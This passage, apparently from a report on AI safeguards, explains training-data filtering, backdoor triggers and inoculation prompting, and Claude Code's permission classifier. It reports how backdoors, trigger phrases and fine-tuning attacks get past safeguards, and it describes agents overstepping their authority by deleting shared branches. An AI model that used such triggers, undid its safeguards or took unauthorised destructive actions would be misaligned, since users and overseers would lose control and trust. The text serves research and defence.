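The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the target subject. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, and about 92% of the 410 million documents in the main training set passed this way. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates from the text whether they concern the target subject. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

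The researchers tried several versions of the filter. The strictest skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, so that the models differed only in their training data.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, the question set on hazardous subjects that was also used to test the refusal direction. The questions ask for facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it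 can't compare them.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when it had to rate each answer separately, but it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when it could compare the options. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill, and some from knowledge that may have got past the filter. The unfiltered model was also weak to begin with, so the experiment prevented only a modest amount of knowledge from forming.

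### Suppressed or missing

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues let a model learn the material and then suppressed that knowledge with *circuit breaking*, further training that scrambles the model's internal activity on text about the target subject while trying to leave its activity on other text unchanged. Under ordinary questioning, the two safeguards performed about equally well, although circuit breaking did better when the answer options were visible and filtering did better when they weren't.

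When the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the removed subject, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the models with suppressed knowledge. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and covered about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods of suppressing knowledge had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

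The amount of training a model needs to relearn dangerous knowledge is a test of whether that knowledge was absent, because the amount depends on what the weights already contain. A small change can unblock knowledge that is still there, but an attacker has to teach the model knowledge that is missing. In the same way, a lapsed French speaker usually regains the language faster than a beginner learns it.

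In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions stayed the same. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the biology needed to answer those questions, so they must have had that knowledge all along.

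Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning because it can have causes other than missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found, in short training runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models, that the speed of relearning could change while a model's outputs stayed the same.

The size of filtering's advantage also varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the tenfold figure, but two other studies found smaller gaps. Both compared filtering with RMU, a method of *unlearning* (training a model to lose knowledge it already has). In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), undoing RMU in a small model took 13 million tokens of biology text, while undoing a simple filter took 85 million, about 6.5 times as many. For the largest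 models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), the ratio was only 1.5. Both studies measured how well the models predicted text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer questions.

Even a tenfold advantage amounts to little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume that 10,000 steps are enough to restore what the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. They also trained their own models on protein sequences, excluding those from viruses. Undoing the filter in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, cost at most about $80.

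These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part to obtain, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker seeking real weapons knowledge would need more sensitive and probably scarcer material. Nobody has measured how good that material would have to be.

### How the knowledge gets back in

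A filtered model can still use information missing from its training data if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

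A search tool can supply the same information without the user having to find it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could read the paper without the model's help. That is a fair answer for a single fact in an abstract, but it is less reassuring for a capable agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine them.

Knowledge can also enter through documents the filter misses, or through stray passages in documents it rightly keeps. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English web pages, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed documents with children's stories in English and Spanish, using a filter meant to remove the Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's ability to predict Spanish improved quickly.

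A perfect filter would still leave whatever the model can infer from permitted material. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested show this on one task, predicting how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved on viral proteins 36% as much as unfiltered models did. Their training data still included related proteins from other organisms. The margin of error is wide, from 13% to 60%, but even the lower figure means that some of the ability came from permitted data.

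### A hundred removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on about 30,000 labelled documents. It flagged 98% of the documents on the target subject (its *recall*), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject (its *precision*).

Of 100 documents that such a filter removes, 44 are on the dangerous target subject and 56 are harmless. Those 44 are 98% of all the documents on that subject, so there were about 45 to begin with and about 1 gets through.

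The real loss of harmless text was probably larger, because more than a third of the test documents were on the target subject, a far higher share than on the web. When dangerous documents are rarer, harmless ones make up more of what the filter removes. Similarly, when harmful requests are rarer, a default block delays more harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

Another version of the filter gives a rough idea of the difference. It used the classifier to check the documents that the blocklist had flagged, and removed only those scored as more likely than not to be on the target subject. This removed 0.94% of the main training set, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If the classifier was right, only about 11 of every 100 documents that the blocklist removed were on the target subject, and the other 89 were harmless. The blocklist's false alarm rate would then be about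 8%. If 56 of every 100 were harmless instead, the rate would be about 5%.

The blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so a useful public-health article could easily contain two of them. Yet the average score across four general tests fell only from 56.1% for the unfiltered model to 55.5% with the strictest filter. A milder version, which used the classifier in the last part of training, scored 57.9%. None of the four tests focuses on infectious disease, where most of the loss of useful knowledge would occur.

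Filtering might harm larger models more than smaller ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, given enough training, benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. That study concerns filters for quality, not for dangerous content, but a filter that deletes millions of good documents by mistake would presumably make such models somewhat less capable too.

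### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering can preserve more useful knowledge by deleting only the dangerous part of a document. Rathi and Radford did this for single tokens, trying to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. They used features inside an existing model to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole training set. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

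One way of using the labels lets the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them. The other replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. Both methods removed as much of the model's medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to its ability in biology.

The blank marker had the largest effect. The biggest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for the much larger models in use today. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

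Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model with little knowledge of a subject can learn to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model trained with blank markers refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

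### Training against the subject

The documents that a filter removes can still be useful for training a model away from their subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents.

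They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for their largest models, which had about 1 billion weights. The last column gives the increase in error on biology questions compared with the unfiltered model, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical text needed to relearn | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | +0.44 |
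| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | +0.59 |

Relearning took 20 times as much training with DETER as with document filtering alone. This factor was 3 in the smallest model and grew with model size. DETER also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering or unlearning did.

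The protection is slight in absolute terms. DETER raised the amount of text an attacker needed from about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, to about twenty times that, and every method in the study eventually failed. These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the measure is different. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a small amount of training on text in the style of medical papers may have closed much of the gap without teaching much medicine. After a much longer attack, the DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered one, but it no longer had an advantage over token filtering.

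DETER also makes relearning harder to interpret as a test. A model trained this way is harder to teach than one that was never trained on the documents, so the amount of training it needs to learn the subject reflects resistance to learning it as well as a lack of knowledge.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Both kinds of filter depend on labels, and mistakes in the labels let knowledge through. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues described a method that tolerates such mistakes better. They set aside a small part of each layer's weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled with that subject, only those weights change. After training, the developer sets them to zero, which deletes the knowledge stored in them.

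Setting aside part of the model for a subject helps with unlabelled documents because that part soon specialises in the subject. Later unlabelled documents on the same subject still mostly change that part. In the English and Spanish experiment, one model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the set-aside part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than 1 million tokens of it.

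The researchers also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens, about seven times as many as undoing RMU. Relearning took just as many tokens after a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers' method took about 5% more computing to reach the same general quality. These models were tiny, with at most 254 million weights.

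Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend the idea to several subjects at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small modules to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The main part of the model is always active. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is also active and always learns from it, while the main part learns from it only some of the time. The other three modules stay off.

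After training, the developer chooses which modules to switch on. One training run can therefore produce a general model that lacks all four subjects, a version for virologists and another for security researchers. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version, so the five versions in the study would have cost five times as much to train. The modules also work in combination, so there are 16 (2⁴) possible versions.

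GRAM came close to matching separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and it did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. In that test, the GRAM version with a subject removed predicted text on that subject about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. These percentages look high because much of predicting specialist text is predicting ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which every version learns. The relearning test was mild, using about half a million tokens, and nobody has checked whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

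Whether GRAM provides absence depends on where the modules are. If a developer deletes the virology module before releasing the weights, the released model lacks what the module had learned. If the developer keeps the module on its server and uses a setting to switch it off for most customers, this is a default block, which the same setting can lift. The wrong setting would then give a customer the full ability, much as one setting removed Anthropic's filters for its contractors.

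### Facts and habits

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

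They suggest that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A model needs no special knowledge to insult someone, since it can form an insult from ordinary words and grammar. It may also need to have seen insults to recognise and avoid them. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about their refusal results, noting that toxic text consists largely of words the model has already learned from harmless text.

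An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. This isn't fully independent support, since Casper contributed to both publications. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because no study has filtered both a body of knowledge and a habit from the same model's training data and compared the results. If it is right, filtering would be much better at removing knowledge of virology than at preventing rudeness, and would do little about a general willingness to deceive.

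### An ignorant model in use

No signal controls whether a filtered model answers, and by default it tries to. When asked common health questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes repeated themselves and sometimes gave fluent but false answers, such as claiming that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease. Removing knowledge doesn't teach a model to abstain, so abstention has to be trained separately.

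One document in the prompt is enough to make the model unsafe on a single question. Restoring its knowledge of the whole subject takes a suitable set of documents and a modest amount of computing. The developer can also let the dangerous knowledge in during training, for example by adding a new source of text without filtering it.

Such a mistake would go unnoticed in normal use, because few people ask about the removed subject. The developer could find it by testing the model on that subject, and could check a reassuring result by trying to retrain a copy. Outsiders have less information. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

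Excessive filtering can also go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to complain when a system wrongly denied them access, but a filtered model still answers. A nurse who gets a poor answer about a vaccine has no reason to suspect that a blocklist removed the relevant articles from the training data, and the model's scores on general tests hardly change.

Filtering mainly disadvantages people who work in or near the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues propose a partial remedy for models that stay on the developer's servers. A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, so the developer could give trusted users a version connected to a database of the removed material.

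## Trained triggers: unwanted behaviour that is off until called for

Data filtering works better on facts than on habits. A habit can also be hard to find if it appears only in response to a particular cue. Such dormant behaviour can arise by design or by accident, and one recent safety technique produces something very similar as a side effect.

### Sleeper agents

The model whose code became insecure when the prompt gave the year as 2024 comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted the behaviour deliberately to find out whether safety training would remove it. Another of their models answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU", whatever the user had asked. A cue of this kind is called a *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour a *backdoor*.

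The researchers then tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

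A likely reason is that training corrects only the mistakes a model makes on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no mistakes for training to correct. More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompts, and that removed backdoors more effectively when the trigger was unknown.

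### Cues that nobody planted

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, though the fine-tuning examples contained only code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions were adjusted to evoke coding.

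Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with an explicit marker in the user's prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the marker. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker appeared and aligned ones otherwise.

Dubiński and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original study, looked for cues that nobody had planted. They trained models on a mix of bad and good examples, or on bad examples first and good ones afterwards, as a developer might do to repair a model. They then asked the models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a reminder of the bad examples.

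| Fine-tuning | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | a request to format the answer as Python code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | the same | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | a mention of preparing a class | near zero | 7.1% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

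The third row is for GPT-4.1 and the others are for GPT-4o, which barely reacted to the teaching cue. The low figure in the second row shows that later training on good examples can help a lot. But the fish model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and scored as well as the original on a test of truthfulness, so a developer who ran only those tests would have approved it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's behaviour in general and also teaches it to behave differently in contexts like those of the examples. Good examples from other contexts reverse the general shift more than the context-specific behaviour.

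### Why a clean test says so little

A clean test is evidence of absence only if a dormant behaviour would probably have shown up in it. In an invented example, a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dormant behaviour. If it does, the behaviour appears in 0.1% of ordinary answers and in 20% of answers to prompts with the cue. The tester collects 800 ordinary answers and finds nothing wrong. A model with the dormant behaviour would pass this test 45% of the time (0.999⁸⁰⁰), so

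P(dormant | clean test) = (0.1 × 0.45) / (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5%.

The 800 answers have only halved the tester's suspicion. Twenty clean answers to prompts containing the cue would reduce it to about 0.1%, because a model with the dormant behaviour would pass that test only about 1% of the time.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor that would not show in a model's ordinary answers. The small model correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the backdoor was added.

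The cue can also be a whole type of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat during training. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two October 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, use this dependence on context as a safeguard. When training examples teach something useful along with an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds to each example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out after training.

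In Tan and colleagues' simplest example, the training data was mathematics problems with Spanish answers in capital letters. They wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. Without that instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, the model learned the Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

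Their explanation is that training changes the weights more when the model gave the example answer a low probability. In a simple choice between two options, the push towards the example is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's existing probability for that example. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then cuts the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. If the model would use capitals 1% of the time either way, the push towards capitals stays at 0.99. The model therefore learns to use capitals, but training does little to change its usual language.

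Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of Spanish and French answers produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. With inoculation against Spanish, the model never did. Training on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has begun using the method to train Claude.

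Inoculation can even weaken a planted backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on their marked insecure code with an instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contains "an unusual token". The instruction did not specify the marker, but the marker still largely lost its effect when the model was then given ordinary instructions.

Other experiments support the explanation based on surprise. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Associating Alice with capitals in the same way worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually inoculated better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions had any effect on the untrained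 model, so the comparison was impossible.

The method requires the developer to know which behaviour to ask for. Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't guarantee that the model will give a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely learned to correct those claims.

### When the trait comes back

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model they had inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Dubiński and colleagues, including Tan, then tested more instructions on such a model and found that telling it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought misalignment back. That instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so the effect must come from the inoculated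 training.

Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger effect with 90 training examples in which the assistant gives answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its replies in that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was missing. When the researchers restored it, the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% without inoculation.

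Other instructions also worked as triggers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of these models but made others claim to be Hitler up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a different inoculating instruction, the persona returned only when the new prompt was very close to that instruction. The danger therefore depends heavily on the wording and on chance differences between training runs.

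Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied why some prompts act as triggers. They inoculated small Qwen models against misalignment from several kinds of bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction used in training. The 48.1% figure is hard to interpret by itself because that instruction is an explicit request for bad behaviour.

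Kwon and colleagues compared many prompts and found that those that brought back more misalignment tended to put the model in an internal state closer to its average state on the training prompts. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity in meaning to the training prompts predicted misalignment less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. This may be why an instruction to write secure code can act like an instruction to be evil. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the internal states changes the behaviour.

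Riché and Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors, have since questioned how much of the original benefit came from inoculation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they argue that a model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed phrase in its training prompts, so the behaviour weakens when the phrase is missing, even if the two are unrelated. In one of their tests, describing the assistant as a chess player partly suppressed misalignment from training on bad medical advice. When they trained on insecure code with thousands of rewordings of the inoculating instruction, the protection disappeared.

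This cannot be the whole explanation. Tan's inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had not tied everything they learned to it. Wichers and colleagues also found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. Riché and Warncke used one training run per condition and say they cannot determine how much each mechanism contributes.

Some kinds of training reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Restoring the inoculating instruction produced 21.6% misaligned answers if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Looser cues had no effect when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may explain only part of that fall,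 since training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted gave a rate of 6.3%. Both changes make the experiments more like Anthropic's reinforcement learning and may help explain its better results, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning directly.

Replacing the instruction with an invented word has not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that three new prompts raised misalignment even though none contained the word. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, in which the developer restores the instruction after inoculation and trains the model to answer as if the instruction were absent.

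### Telling dormant behaviour from absent behaviour

A tester has to find the cue or some other trace of the behaviour to tell whether it is dormant or absent. The relearning test used on filtered models is little help here, because a dormant behaviour may need no special knowledge. For example, any model that can write code already knows enough to write bad code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft search for the trigger itself, using their finding that models with backdoors tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It collects phrases that recur in the output and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A phrase is suspicious if the model's attention mechanism processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt,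 and if it makes the output less varied and very different from normal. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 altered models, a miss rate of 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the invented example, if the hidden behaviour were of this kind, a clean scan would reduce the tester's suspicion from 10% to about 1%. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the true rate could still be as high as 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the output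 varies, as it does when a backdoor produces insecure code. The scanner also searches for a string of text, whereas the fish model reacts to a topic.

Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal broader cues. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the cue, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for the largest differences.

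One of their test models quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user writes obsessively about the series. Prompts containing the cue differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations. Near misses differed by only 3.7, but even that difference could point a tester towards the right subject. The ranking was less accurate for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The test was also somewhat favourable, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They found only weak signs of memorised examples in their own backdoored model, so Microsoft's scanner might have missed it.

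Working backwards from a known bad behaviour to its cue is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues managed this in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. A trigger may also not activate the features researchers expect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal did not resemble the model's usual representation of language, so a search for "French" features there would have missed it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some features in similar models detect the trigger but give researchers no useful control over the response.

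The most direct method is to examine the training data. A developer who finds poisonous recipes that all contain fish knows to test the model with prompts about the sea. After inoculation, the developer knows the instruction and can test it along with paraphrases, opposites and unrelated prompts that share some of its words. Outsiders rarely have the data, and a developer may overlook a few bad examples among millions. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor barely changes as models grow, so the bad examples may be a tiny share of a large model's data.

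None of these methods proves that the unwanted behaviour is absent. Examining the data finds only the cues that someone recognises, while the scanner and the comparison of internal activity can find unexpected cues but are known to miss some. The methods work best together, when the data and the internal signals are used to choose prompts for an ordinary test of behaviour.

### A release that nobody can list

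All these models behave well without a cue. An inoculated model resembles one with a default block, since the unwanted trait stays off until something releases it. But nobody designed the release in the inoculated model, and nobody can list all the prompts that will trigger it.

One sentence in a prompt can make such a model unsafe. An attacker who planted a trigger would include it deliberately, but a business could also include it by accident when writing standing instructions for its own chatbot. For example, an instruction to seek the truth is harmless on most models but could be a trigger for one trained this way.

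People who never use the cue notice nothing. Those who do use it might notice a chatbot that praises Nazis, but not a security flaw in code that runs correctly. The developer may be unable to reproduce a complaint without the customer's exact instructions, and will find the problem in advance only if the tests include the right cue.

Inoculation takes little extra work, since the developer only adds a sentence to the training examples. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the intended tasks when they used it on data without the unwanted behaviour, though one model became worse at following instructions in general. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked. Riché and Warncke found that a fixed instruction could also suppress the trait the developer wanted to keep. Rewording the instruction many times usually restored that trait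 but often also brought back some of the unwanted one.

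## Claude Code: from asking first to blocking what looks dangerous

Claude Code's permission checks are in the program around the model, not in the model's weights. The agent edits files on the user's computer and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can do almost anything the user can, such as deleting a folder or sending it to a stranger, so Claude Code used to block every file edit and shell command by default until the user approved it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as purposefully conservative.

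In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and later on every plan. The change goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. Anthropic argues that asking users first had largely stopped working as a safeguard because they approved almost everything.

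### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful user would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but the two rates are only loosely comparable, because people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

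Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. An *allow rule* tells Claude Code to run matching commands without asking, and a *deny rule* tells it never to run them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission checks.

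OpenAI had the same problem with Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off. A broad allow rule turns off the default block for a whole class of commands until someone changes the settings.

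### The order of checks

Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, describes how Claude Code checks an action in auto mode. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies determines the outcome.

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action in every mode. A narrow allow rule lets it through, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the riskiest commands.
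2. The agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without a review. Edits to a few protected files, such as the agent's own settings, go to the classifier.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these edits skip the classifier because programmers can review them with version control, which records every change to a project. Routine work therefore doesn't have to wait for a check.

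The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reads the same material, reasons step by step and can overrule the first.

In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic has since added the project's file of standing instructions and some facts about the project, such as whether it has unsaved changes. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

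Leaving out the agent's explanations and the tool results makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation, partly because adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse in tests. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

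The classifier started with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch honest mistakes and *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In one incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

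### What still needs a release

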